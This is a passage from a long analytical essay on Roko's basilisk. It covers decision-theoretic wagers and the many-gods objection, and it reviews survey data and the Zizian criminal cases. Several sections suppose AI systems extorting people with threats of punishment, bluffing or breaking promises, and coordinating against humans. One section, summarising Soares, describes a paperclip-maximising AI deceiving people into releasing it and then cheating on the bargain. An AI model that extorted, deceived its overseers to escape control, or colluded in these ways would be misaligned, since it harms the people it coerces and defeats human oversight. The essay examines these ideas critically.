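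Larger punishments may also be less likely for a simpler reason. If threatening a person with 10,000 units of punishment is enough to make them give up 20, an AI that wants help gains nothing by threatening a trillion, and carrying out the larger threat would probably use more resources. This applies only to an AI that punishes people to influence them, since a spiteful one might not care how much it used.

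Ben's decision depends heavily on how fast the probability falls. At 10,000 units, his expected loss from refusing is about 0.27 units. If the probability falls in proportion as the punishment grows, the expected loss stays at 0.27 however bad the punishment gets. But if making the punishment 100 times worse only makes it 10 times less likely, his expected loss at 100 million units is about 27 units, and he has reason to help. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that assigning lower probabilities to larger stakes is the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger, but that it could still leave people taking some long shots.

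### The case for giving in

If every way of resisting the mugger has drawbacks, yielding might be the least bad option. Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to avoid yielding in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers a series of trades. Each new ticket is good for ten times as many years as the last, but its chance of working is 0.999 times as high.

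Any single trade looks excellent because it offers ten times as much life and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 1,000 trades, the ticket still has a 37% chance of working. After 50,000, the chance is below one in a billion trillion, so the person has given up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features: recklessness, timidity or non-transitivity. A reckless theory ranks each ticket in the series above the one before and the last above the first, so it implies that any certain good is worth giving up for a tiny enough chance of a vast one. A timid theory doesn't rank every ticket above the one before, so it implies that it is sometimes better to pass up an arbitrarily large gain than to take a tiny extra risk. A non-transitive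 theory ranks each ticket above the one before but doesn't rank the last above the first. This violates the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The same series works for punishments. Ten years of torture with a probability of 0.999 seems worse than one year for certain, and a hundred years with a slightly lower probability seems worse again. Enough such steps imply that a tiny chance of unimaginably long torture is worse than a certain year of it. Someone who accepts that conclusion can't easily dismiss the basilisk just because it is improbable.

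Hayden Wilkinson, a philosopher who defends fanaticism outright, thinks its consequences are easier to accept than those of rejecting it. One difficulty with rejecting it is that distant events start to matter to people's decisions. If there is a limit to how good the world's history can be, saving a million people adds less when history already contains more happiness, so whether to gamble on saving them could depend on how happy people were in the ancient Indus Valley. According to Wilkinson's Indology argument, a person who rejects fanaticism may even have to choose one option while knowing that they would prefer the other whatever they learned about ancient India.

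*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines this argument and a related one by Beckstead and Thomas. Russell found that the general principles behind them are also inconsistent with fanaticism, although more restricted versions support it. He called the situation unstable and considered all the consistent views very strange. The worry about ancient India also has less force for the basilisk than in ethics. Ben is protecting himself, so he can limit how much his own suffering counts without limiting the value of the world. The argument from the devil's tickets is harder for him to avoid because it concerns one person's life.

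The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to Beckstead and Thomas in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He argues that people did without formal decision theory for almost all of history and can put it aside when it leads to paradox, as it does with huge values. That lets Ben refuse the mugger and the basilisk without calculating anything. But Ben can't tell from this argument when a value is too large for the theory, and someone else could use the same argument as an excuse to ignore an inconvenient risk.

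### Does a 1% chance settle the matter?

Two philosophers recently argued about a more respectable wager, the longtermist case for reducing the risk of human extinction. Longtermists think improving the far future should be a major priority today, mainly because so many people might live in it. Their case often relies on the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk of extinction is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk stayed high, humanity would soon die out from some other cause, so preventing one disaster would gain little. David Thorstad had argued that the hypothesis is probably false.

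In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) replied that to show the expected stakes are low, a critic has to show that the high-stakes hypothesis has a vanishingly small probability, not just that it is probably false. Even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, unless some other possibility has stakes just as large in the opposite direction.

Thorstad called this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)* in December 2025, and objected that the 1% needs its own argument. He invented a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and said he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argued that countless strong claims about the far future are incompatible with one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. The version of the time of perils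 that gives the highest values combines several strong claims, and he didn't think it obvious that the combination deserved a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

He added that the case gets weaker each time someone makes this move. A person who answers every doubt with "but there's at least a 1% chance" divides the expected value by 100 each time, and enough of these divisions would make even an optimistic estimate of the future's value small.

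In the comments, Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used the 1% figure to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thought the true figure negligible. He also thought the time of carols was far less credible than the time of perils. In a footnote to *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, he had already said that people may give a claim a vanishingly low probability if they sincerely think it deserves one, and that he is inclined to dismiss Pascalian muggers this way.

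Chappell and Thorstad disagree less about the multiplication than about who has to justify the 1%. Chappell is right about the multiplication. If the basilisk had a 1% chance of being real, refusing would carry an expected loss of 100 units and helping a loss of only 20, so calling it "very unlikely" wouldn't answer the argument. Thorstad is right that being unable to refute a claim doesn't make it 1% likely. Someone who gives each of the basilisk's six premises a 1% chance because they can't refute it ends up with a one-in-a-trillion chance that the whole argument is right. Helping would then make sense only if the punishment were worse than 20 trillion units.

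A defender of the basilisk can always make the punishment worse than that. Thorstad's point about losing zeros works against longtermists because their estimates depend on facts about how many people could live in the future. It works against the basilisk only if the punishment also has a limit, or if the probability of the punishment falls as its size grows.

Thorstad also criticises a use of the gambit by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who argues that anyone unsure whether fanaticism is true should mostly act as though it were, because so much more is at stake if it is. But this assumes that people should deal with their doubts about fanaticism by multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes, which someone who rejects fanaticism denies.

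### How a person's view predicts their answer

Many people hold one of these positions without ever having heard of it. Somebody who says "that's too unlikely to worry about" is using a threshold. "The more you threaten me, the less I believe you" is roughly the leverage penalty, and "you can't be too careful" is close to fanaticism. People who agree on how probable a punishment is can therefore respond quite differently to a wager argument. The table gives Ben's answer under four of the positions, assuming he would lose 20 units by helping and sees a 1 in 37,000 chance of a punishment of 10,000 units.

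| Ben's habit | Punishment of 10,000 units | Punishment of a trillion units | What would change his second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies every stake by its probability | refuses | helps | a probability below 1 in 50 billion |
| Counts no loss as more than 500,000 units | refuses | refuses | a probability above 1 in 25,000 |
| Ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000 and multiplies the rest | refuses | helps | a probability below 1 in 100,000 |
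| Lowers the probability in proportion to the punishment | refuses | refuses | evidence that makes the threat about 75 times as likely |

The four Bens agree about the smaller punishment, so an ordinary conversation about the basilisk might never reveal that they reason differently. They disagree when somebody makes the punishment larger. People aren't always consistent, and the same person may act on one small chance by buying lottery tickets and ignore another by leaving their seat belt off.

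Ana, by contrast, puts the probability at 1 in 5, so she has reason to help under any of these habits, and would even if the punishment were only 200 units. Her view of fanaticism hardly matters, and an argument against paying Pascal's mugger wouldn't change her decision. She would have to change her mind about the premises. The Ben who multiplies everything already doubts the premises, and more doubt of the ordinary kind won't help him, because he would have to lower his probability to 1 in 50 billion, which is very hard to justify. But his calculation includes only the AI that would punish him for refusing, and leaves out any that would punish him for helping.

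## Comparing the threat with rival threats and promises

An AI that punishes people for helping is as easy to imagine as Roko's. It might have defeated a rival AI that they helped. It might punish people who give in to extortion, in order to discourage extortion. It might even punish everyone who worked on any AI, because it concluded that building AI was reckless.

Pascal's critics have used rivals of this kind since the eighteenth century, when Denis Diderot remarked that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". Philosophers call this the many-gods objection. People often state it too simply, against both Pascal and the basilisk.

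### From one rival god to several

Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* begins with two gods, one who saves only Christians and one who saves only Muslims. If salvation is infinitely good, Pascal's calculation can't decide between the two faiths, but choosing either still looks better than choosing neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* calls this the "ecumenical" response. Critics can answer it by adding a god who saves only sceptics, or Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people for wagering on him.

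Applied to the basilisk, the ecumenical response would be to help whichever AI seems closest to completion and hope that it spares you. That would be a bad plan if the AI punished everyone who had worked on AI, including its own builders.

If the stakes are infinite, even the slightest chance of a god who saves sceptics gives disbelief an infinite expected value. Some critics rest their objection on this point, but Duncan thinks this "ambitious" version fails, because a near-certain chance of an infinite reward is obviously better than a one-in-a-million chance. To make probabilities matter again, he replaces the infinite reward with an arbitrarily large finite one. The mere possibility of a rival god is then no longer enough to support the objection.

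### Two opposed AIs

Suppose an AI called Red would punish anyone who had heard of it and did not help, while an AI called Blue would punish anyone who had helped Red. Either punishment is a loss of *H*, and helping Red costs *D*. Let *x* be the probability that Red comes to exist and carries out its threat, and *y* the probability that Blue does. A person who refuses has an expected loss of *x* × *H*, and a person who helps has an expected loss of *D* + *y* × *H*. Helping is therefore better only if

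*x* − *y* > *D* ÷ *H*.

Duncan derives the same condition for Pascal's wager, replacing *D* with the worldly drawbacks of belief and *H* with the value of salvation.

Ana gives Red a probability of 0.19. If she loses 20 units by helping and 10,000 by being punished, *D* ÷ *H* is 0.002, so she has reason to refuse only if she gives Blue a probability of at least 0.188. If she thinks Blue is 1% less likely than Red, its probability is 0.1881, which is just high enough. If she thinks Blue is half as likely as Red, she should still help.

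Ben gives Red a probability of 0.000027, so he has reason to help only if the punishment is enormous. The table shows his expected losses if both AIs threaten a trillion units.

| Ben's probability for Blue | Loss if he helps Red | Loss if he refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20 | 27,000,000 | help |
| 1% lower than for Red | 26,730,020 | 27,000,000 | help |
| The same as for Red | 27,000,020 | 27,000,000 | refuse |
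| 1% higher than for Red | 27,270,020 | 27,000,000 | refuse |

If the probabilities are equal, the threats cancel out and Ben saves his 20 units by refusing. But if Blue is even 1% less likely, helping is better by about 270,000 units. Ben has reason to refuse only if Blue is at least as likely as Red, or less likely by no more than about one part in a million. Nobody can estimate the probability of either AI that precisely.

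Duncan thinks a more modest version of the many-gods objection survives this problem. He thinks scripture provides some evidence, though very weak, for a god who saves only Christians. But a god who left people without enough evidence would be less unjust if he saved those who therefore withheld belief than if he saved those who believed anyway. Duncan considers both gods so improbable that nobody can tell which is likelier, in which case Pascal's calculation favours neither choice.

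Ben may be in the same position. Hájek and Jackson ask how likely it is that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Few people could give an exact number. If the most Ben can say is that Blue's probability is within 1% of Red's, he should help at one end of that range and refuse at the other. A defender of the threat could insist that Ben must have a best guess and should act on it, but a slight change in that guess could reverse his decision, with hundreds of thousands of units apparently at stake each time. That is a good reason to distrust the calculation at such stakes, although it doesn't show that the two threats are equally likely.

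### What could make one AI likelier than the other?

Developers' aims are one possible source of evidence. No AI company is trying to build Red or Blue, and companies generally train their models not to hurt people, which lowers both probabilities. If an AI did end up with roughly human morals and a desire to punish, it might blame people who gave in to an extortionist more than people who refused. This argument is similar to Duncan's point about the less unjust god and slightly favours Blue, but it is mostly guesswork.

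Simplicity is a weak reason to think Red is more likely than Blue. Blue seems more complex because a description of it has to mention Red. Under Solomonoff induction, which penalises longer descriptions, ten more binary digits would make Blue about 1,000 times less likely, so the threats would be far from cancelling out. But Red and Blue could both be following the rule "punish people who made my existence less likely", which anyone who helped a competitor has broken. And "punish everyone who worked on AI" is a simpler rule than Roko's, which exempts people who hadn't heard the argument. A rule's length in English is also weak evidence of how likely an AI is to end up following it.

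There is a better case for thinking Red likelier than Blue, because Red's threat is famous. An AI that punishes people to influence them gains nothing from a threat nobody has heard of, and many more people have heard of Roko's basilisk than of any AI like Blue. But both Red and Blue would still do better to bluff. Ben doesn't have to find Blue's threat believable, as long as he has no better reason to believe Red's.

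Fame also makes a possibility easier to notice, and people can mistake this for evidence that it is likely. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a "many muggers" response to Pascal's mugging. The mugger's offer stands out because he has just made it, but Pascal might also receive rewards that nobody has mentioned if he keeps his wallet. Hiller and Hasan argue that Pascal can discount the offer if there are many such rewards and they are symmetrical with it. He then doesn't need a new formula for his probabilities every time the mugger improves the offer. Ben can use the same response only if the AIs nobody talks about are symmetrical with Red.

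A defender of the basilisk could reply that an AI is a much more serious possibility than an arbitrary god, because people are trying to build one and may succeed within decades. This is true, and it is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the basilisk as no more likely than a mugger with magic powers. But it only supports the premise that a superintelligence will exist, which Red and Blue share. If it makes both AIs ten times as likely, the difference between their probabilities also becomes ten times as large, but we still don't know which AI is more likely.

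### Could the rivals join forces?

Another reply is that the AIs might not remain rivals. If an AI can bargain with people in its past by reasoning about them, possible AIs should be able to bargain with one another in the same way. Most of them would want to exist, so they might agree to punish anyone who didn't help create a superintelligence, whichever one it was. Blue would then drop its threat, and Ben would have no opposing threat to weigh against Red's.

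Blue might not accept this deal. If the first superintelligence takes control of the world, any help Red gets comes at Blue's expense, so Blue would want a share of whatever Red wins. Some of the possible AIs would also care about people and give up something to prevent torture, so the same ability to coordinate could produce an agreement not to extort people at all. A defender might answer that AIs with human-friendly values would be a small minority, but nobody knows how to count the possible AIs or how much each would contribute to the bargain.

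Even a united group would do better to bluff, and it would gain little from any one person's help. Several companies are already racing to build more capable AI, so one more helper hardly changes the chance that somebody will create a superintelligence. An AI that wants one particular design to win has a stronger motive to recruit people, but it is also the most likely to have rivals.

### Leben's two catastrophes

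In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the philosopher Derek Leben uses cancellation to argue about whether to build superintelligent AI. He starts with the case against building it, which is that any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, and that AI might plausibly destroy humanity, which would be an infinite loss. He specifies a plausible chance to exclude worries like the claim in a 2008 lawsuit that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

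Leben finds this argument credible but incomplete. Humanity might also die out because it had no superintelligent AI to help it survive some other danger. If both catastrophes are plausible, he argues, the two infinite losses cancel. Only the finite benefits are left, such as an end to poverty and disease, and they favour building AI. (Hájek and Jackson cite him only for the opposite conclusion, that the risks outweigh the benefits.)

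This works only because he treats both losses as infinite. Suppose instead that extinction is a loss of a billion units, with a 10% chance if people build the AI and a 1% chance if they don't. The expected losses are 100 million and 10 million, so the benefits of AI would have to be worth more than 90 million units to justify building it. If extinction is an infinite loss, this difference disappears, because 10% of infinity and 1% of infinity are both infinite.

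Two infinite losses don't cancel in ordinary arithmetic, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. An infinite loss plus a finite benefit is still an infinite loss, so the calculation doesn't rank either option above the other. A natural way to break the tie is to choose the option less likely to lead to catastrophe, just as one would choose the better chance of an infinite reward. But then the finite benefits decide the question only if the two catastrophes are about equally likely. Leben also doesn't consider building the AI later, which might reduce the first danger without adding much to the second.

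### Superintelligences that reward good conduct

A future AI might also promise rewards. On April Fools' Day 2018, the blogger Scott Alexander described a superintelligence that would reward people for being good. His argument assumes that every logically consistent universe exists, and that superintelligences in different universes can work out what the others are like and bargain with them without contact.

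Alexander first considered two AIs that meet in the same universe, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks. If the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could avoid the war by merging into one AI that weights the two goals 60–40. He suggested that superintelligences in different universes would likewise adopt shared values. They might give weak members extra weight, since each could reason that it might have been weak itself. The alliance would try to satisfy everyone who joined it, and Alexander identified it with the moral law. To reward good people in universes it can't reach, it could simulate copies of them from the moment they die.

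Alexander compared this to Roko's basilisk, except that the alliance would ask people only to be good. Anyone who already means to behave well would therefore give up little by taking the wager. But the argument depends on a long series of speculative assumptions, and even if they were all true, the alliance's values might not look much like human morality. If most superintelligences wanted something like paperclips, the alliance would too. People also have very little to offer the alliance in return for a place in it.

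In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) makes a more cautious argument. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powers whose preferences dominate on the largest scale. These might be advanced civilisations, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. If the host has norms, people have moral reasons to respect them, and also selfish reasons if the host's treatment of people depends on whether they do. Bostrom suggests that the host may want humanity to build a superintelligence, which could find out what the norms are and follow them better than people can, and that it may dislike delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds one.

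Bostrom acknowledges that the host might consist of powers that want incompatible things, which makes it harder to treat this as another wager in favour of building AI. But he gives a reason to expect more of them to favour a superintelligence than to oppose it. An AI that shared the host's values would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, so creating it would carry little risk for the host. This asymmetry could support a wager, but only on building an AI that respects the host's norms, and Bostrom says the host may not want a quarrelsome one. It is therefore not a reason to help any AI project that asks.

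*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique of Bostrom's paper, lists what the idea of a cosmic host requires. The host's members would have to be rational in some sense, coordinate with one another and have stable preferences about the whole cosmos. Some of those preferences would have to give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence would have to be able to discover them. The critique adds that advanced civilisations might prefer to hide from one another, or to stay dormant for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computing is more efficient. According to the critique, a rule that holds only because a stronger party can easily enforce it is domination rather than a norm. People might still have selfish reasons to obey such a rule, but the moral reasons would be weaker.

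### Decision theory is no guarantee of kindness

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, has argued that people misunderstand logical decision theories when they hope that an AI following one would treat humanity well because such agents cooperate. An agent following such a theory takes only box B in Newcomb's problem because that gets it more money. Likewise, an AI that wants paperclips would share the universe with people only if sharing got it more paperclips.

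Soares imagines people deciding whether to release such an AI in return for half the universe. They don't fully understand how it works, so they guess it has a 50% chance of keeping its word, and they let it out. An AI that intends to cheat would look the same to them, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips. Keeping the bargain would benefit the AI only if people could tell the two kinds apart and would release only the honest one. Soares adds that anyone who understood AIs that well could probably build a friendly one and wouldn't need the bargain.

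The AI might still preserve some people's minds in case kind aliens wanted to buy them. But Soares says those people would then owe their survival to the aliens' compassion, and decision theory would have little to do with it.

A person who can't tell whether an AI would punish them usually can't tell whether it would reward them either, so the AI has no reason to do either just to influence them. Someone who dismisses Roko's threat as a bluff for this reason should be just as doubtful about a promise of paradise from the same AI.

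### Is a promise easier to believe than a threat?

Keeping a promise often uses fewer resources than carrying out a threat. In the earlier example, where 10% of people help in either case, the AI got 10 units per person by bluffing and 9.1 by carrying out the threat, because it had to punish the 90% who refused. If rewarding someone also uses 1 unit, a false promise brings in 10 units too, but keeping the promise leaves 9.9, because the AI has to reward only the 10% who helped. The AI does better by breaking its word in both cases, but it gains only 0.1 units per person by breaking the promise, compared with 0.9 by not carrying out the threat. If most people helped, carrying out the threat would use fewer resources than keeping the promise.

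A benevolent AI might also keep a promise because it wanted its helpers to be happy, and it would have no similar reason to torture anyone. But it would probably want everyone else to be happy too, so people would gain little by helping it. The promise is a reason to help only if the AI would treat its helpers better than other people. It might do so out of gratitude, but that is another assumption about its character.

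Logical decision theories recommend accepting trades that benefit both sides, because people who accept them get more offers. In an ordinary trade, each side has some way of finding out whether the other will do its part. But a person who helps a future AI in return for a reward has to act first and cannot check whether the AI will exist or keep its promise.

Rival promises can cancel in the same way as rival threats. If Red would reward its helpers and Blue would reward people who had refused to help Red, the same condition applies, with *H* as the size of the reward. Ben could ignore both offers and be no worse off than if neither AI had existed. The threats could leave him worse off, because if either is real, one of his two choices will lead to punishment.

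## Finding out how many people are persuaded

Ana and Ben are invented, so their numbers can't show how many real people accept the argument. The best evidence is a 2016 online survey of LessWrong users and the site's "diaspora", the many writers and readers who had moved to other blogs. According to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016), by the LessWrong user Ingres, the survey ran from 24 March to 1 May and had 3,083 respondents. Their median age was 26, more than four in five were male, and just over half lived in the United States.

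Ingres gave the basilisk a whole section, because one or two questions would have left the results open to speculation in every direction.

### What the respondents answered

Of the 2,077 people who answered the first question, 73.2% knew what the thought experiment was. Another 7.6% had heard of it without knowing what it was, and 19.2% had never heard of it. Of those who said where they had read the argument, about a fifth named Roko's post, nearly as many named RationalWiki, and 4.4% named a news article.

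The survey then asked whether "Roko's argument for the Basilisk" was correct, and 1,469 people answered. Of these, 71.8% said no, 5.1% (75 people) said yes, and 23.1% said that it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. Someone might choose the last answer if they accepted the decision theory but thought a real AI would do better to bluff. Counting everyone in the last two groups as a believer in the threat would give 28%, which is probably far too high.

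Ingres also asked whether thought experiments like the basilisk are dangerous.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No | 809 | just over half |
| Yes, because they make everybody involved look foolish | 253 | 16.7% |
| Yes, for social reasons (a cult might use them, for example) | 194 | 12.8% |
| Yes, for both decision-theory and social reasons | 136 | 9% |
| Yes, for decision-theory reasons | 63 | 4.2% |
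| Yes, for other reasons | 54 | 3.6% |

199 people saw a danger in the decision theory, but only 36 of them called Roko's argument correct. The others may have thought that somebody could repair the argument. More surprisingly, 39 of the 75 who called it correct saw no danger in the decision theory. Anyone who accepts the argument should think it dangerous to the people who hear it, so some of the 75 probably meant something weaker by "correct".

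### Worry and donations

About one respondent in five (20.6%) had felt some anxiety about the basilisk at some point. More than half of these people said it was only because they worried about everything. A separate question was about the longest time they had spent worrying.

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
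| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| A day to a week | 80 | 5.3% |
| One to three months | 7 | 0.5% |
| Nine months or more | 6 | 0.4% |

Ingres wrote that 93.8% of the people who had worried did so for no more than an hour, but that figure includes the 714 who hadn't worried at all. Without them it is 88%. The answers to the two questions are also hard to reconcile, since 804 people reported spending some time worrying but only 331 reported ever feeling anxious. Perhaps some of the 804 counted time spent puzzling over the argument.

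When asked whether they were worrying about the basilisk at that moment, 1.8% of the survey's respondents said yes, and another 3.7% said yes, but only because they worried about everything. These figures may be too high, because the respondents had just read a series of questions about worry and the basilisk.

Auerbach had suggested in *Slate* that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". In the survey, autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about it, but the increase was much larger for people with anxiety disorders and especially for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with schizophrenia were less likely to have felt anxious, though Ingres suspected this was because the sample included so few of them.

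Some critics had accused the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of profiting from the basilisk, so Ingres compared donations. The people who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have given money to MIRI. But they gave only about 5% of the total, roughly $6,600, which matched their 5% share of the respondents. People who had ever worried about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to have donated, and their most common donation was $10.

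These figures can't show that the basilisk made anyone donate. People who take AI risk seriously are more likely to give to MIRI, and they are also more likely to worry about a strange argument about AI. Ingres thought this explanation was more likely, but admitted that the survey couldn't test it. The size of the donations is evidence against fear as the motive, since giving $10 would be unlikely to spare anyone from punishment by Roko's AI. Ingres also warned that one person lying plausibly about their income could distort the totals.

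Suppose, though, that the basilisk did cause the whole difference, and that 20% of people who had worried gave money, compared with 10% of the rest (both percentages are invented). That would be about 33 extra donors among the 1,606 people who answered the question about anxiety, or 1 in 49. With the figures used earlier, a threat benefits the AI overall if it changes the behaviour of more than 1 person in 101. This threat would therefore benefit the AI if each donation were worth as much to it as the 100 units assumed there, although a bluff would have worked just as well on these people.

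### How far to trust the 5%

The respondents were volunteers willing to fill in a questionnaire that typically took 40 minutes. The figure of 5.1% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point if it came from a random sample of 1,469 people, but that calculation doesn't work for volunteers. About a third of them never answered the first basilisk question. The survey may have missed people whom the argument had badly frightened, since they might have left these blogs long before or closed the survey on reaching that section, while people who found it funny had more reason to continue.

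The sample also differed somewhat from the group journalists were writing about. Only 13.4% of those who answered a question about blogs read LessWrong regularly, whereas 63.7% regularly read Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. The sample was also very different from the general public, most of whom have had no reason to think about timeless decision theory.

A few people will agree with almost anything on a survey, because they are joking, careless or annoyed. Alexander called their share the "lizardman constant", after a 2013 poll in which 4% of American voters said that shape-shifting lizard people control the world. If 4% of the respondents here answered yes for such reasons, they would account for about 59 of the 75 yes answers, leaving 16 sincere believers, or about 1% of respondents. Ingres regretted not asking whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus, which would have helped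 estimate the rate of insincere answers in this survey.

Three other checks give little reason to change the figure. Eight of the 75 had said they didn't know what the basilisk was, and leaving them out lowers the share to 4.6%. Another eight people skipped the first basilisk question but answered the one on depression just after the section. If all eight were secret believers, the share would rise to 5.6%. The survey also listed a made-up story to catch people who claimed to have read everything, and only one of the 75 claimed to have read it. This suggests that few of them were habitual jokers, although they could still have been joking about the basilisk.

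The wording of the question is a bigger problem than the joke answers. People could answer yes to "Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety" whether they had felt uneasy for a second or slept badly for a year. "Roko's argument" could also mean either the original argument or the popular version, so two people could both have answered yes and then done opposite things. The survey didn't include the most useful question for judging whether the threat works, which is whether anyone had changed their behaviour because of the argument.

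Nobody seems to have repeated these questions or put them to the general public. The results are ten years old and predate ChatGPT. More people would probably accept the first premise today, but that wouldn't necessarily change the minds of those who doubted the AI's motives.

The survey suggests, as a rough estimate, that in a community unusually familiar with the ideas behind the basilisk, most people who knew the argument rejected it, somewhere between 1% and 6% accepted it in some sense, and a much smaller group worried about it for a long time.

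### Reports of panic

Press accounts have often given a different impression. In *Slate*, Auerbach described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" by the basilisk. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger objected that Auerbach's article did not address how many of them, if any, believed in it. He thought people had inferred the panic mainly from Yudkowsky's decision to delete the post and ban the subject.

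The article also said that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, an attack on fears of superintelligence, quotes this claim as a sign of how much power rationalists ascribe to a future AI. By 2021, Wikipedia's article on LessWrong said that the post had caused nervous breakdowns. The Croatian tabloid 24sata still had a version of the story in July 2026. Its article *Uznemirujući misaoni eksperiment oko AI-ja* says that some members of the community suffered insomnia and deep existential fear, and tells readers that they have just become targets.

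Roko's post contains only one case, the person at the Singularity Institute who had nightmares. Reading the post can't have caused the nightmares, since the post describes them. Years later the person explained, through another LessWrong user, that the anxiety had been about acausal blackmail and simulations in general, not the basilisk in particular. They had felt it before and during a stay at the institute in 2009–10. They wouldn't have called any of it a nervous breakdown, and it had since faded.

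Some people do seem to have suffered. RationalWiki's article exists partly because worried LessWrong readers were emailing the person who started it. The ban prevented them from discussing their worries on the site. In the 2016 survey, thirteen people, under 1% of those who answered, said they had worried for a month or more. Some may have been joking, but their answers are better evidence of lasting distress than the story about breakdowns.

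### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

The most serious case of apparent influence is Ziz LaSota, a blogger once on the edges of the same community. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that she had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

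LaSota was afraid of AIs that would punish her for working against them, whereas in both Roko's original argument and the popular version, the AI punishes people for doing too little to create it. She imagined them acting together, much like the possible AIs that might agree to punish anyone who stood in their way. If she believed in that threat, it gave her a selfish reason to stop trying to save the world, but no reason to hurt anybody.

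Outsiders call the people around her Zizians, and investigators have linked the group to six deaths. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* outlines the events. In 2022 a member of the group died during an attack on a landlord in California, and the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, died in Pennsylvania later that year. In January 2025 somebody killed the landlord, and three days later a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont killed another member of the group and David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent.

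The courts have settled very little of this. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported in February that seven members were in jail in three states and none of their cases had gone to trial. Teresa Youngblut, whom prosecutors accuse of opening fire on the border agents, has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. Ramer's *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* reported in June that a Pennsylvania prosecutor had charged Zajko over her parents' deaths and that the authorities didn't think she had acted alone.

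Authorities describe LaSota as the group's apparent leader, but they haven't charged her with any of the killings. *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026) reports that she pleaded not guilty in a federal case over illegal possession of guns and ammunition, and that she faces a sentence of up to 15 years. At a hearing on 12 November 2026 she asked to conduct her own defence, and *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that she will do so.

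None of this shows that fear of a future AI led to the violence. The victims were a landlord, a couple whose daughter belonged to the group, and a border agent who had stopped a car. Killing them would neither speed up nor prevent the creation of an AI, so it is hard to see how anyone could have used any version of the basilisk to justify it. News reports describe a mixture of radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI, and don't single out one of them as the cause. In the court filings that The Independent quotes, Zajko complains about jailhouse informers, lying police and a murderous government, but the quoted passages don't mention AI.

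The basilisk could still have had an indirect effect, for example by helping to convince LaSota that ordinary rules didn't apply to someone in her position. The trials may produce evidence of this. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that has taught reasoning skills in the same community, blamed a broader belief, that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody. She told *The New York Times* that this belief is already "a chunk of the way" towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult. Far more people hold it than accept the basilisk argument, and hardly any of them have become violent.

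LaSota is one person who took a threat of this general kind seriously. More than 1,500 respondents to the 2016 survey knew about the basilisk, so a single extreme case is almost no evidence of what usually happens to people who hear of it.

### Politeness as insurance

Surveys about whether people are polite to AI offer some evidence on a milder fear, that future AIs will remember how people treated earlier ones. The most quoted figure comes from a December 2024 survey by the publisher Future, which owns the technology site TechRadar. Novyny.LIVE's *Afraid of a machine uprising* gives the sample as 510 people in the US and 518 in the UK. About half of them used AI, and of those, 67% in the US and 71% in the UK said they were polite to it.

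TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reported that 12% of respondents were polite in case of a robot uprising, but other accounts disagree about which group the 12% is a share of. GovTech's *How many people are polite to AI* treats it as a share of polite American users, 82% of whom said they were polite because it was a nice thing to do, which leaves 6% unexplained. EnterpriseAM's *Why we’re polite to an AI that doesn’t care* says the other 18% of polite users all act out of fear. Since 67% of American AI users are polite, and 18% of 67% is 12%, the figure most likely refers to all American AI users, polite or not.

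The difference matters because the groups are small. The American sample included about 260 AI users, of whom about 174 were polite. Twelve per cent is 21 people if it refers to the polite users, 31 if it refers to all the users, and 61 if it refers to the whole American sample. If 82% and 18% account for everyone who was polite, the respondents also had only two reasons to choose from, and some people probably picked one of them because it sounds like a joke.

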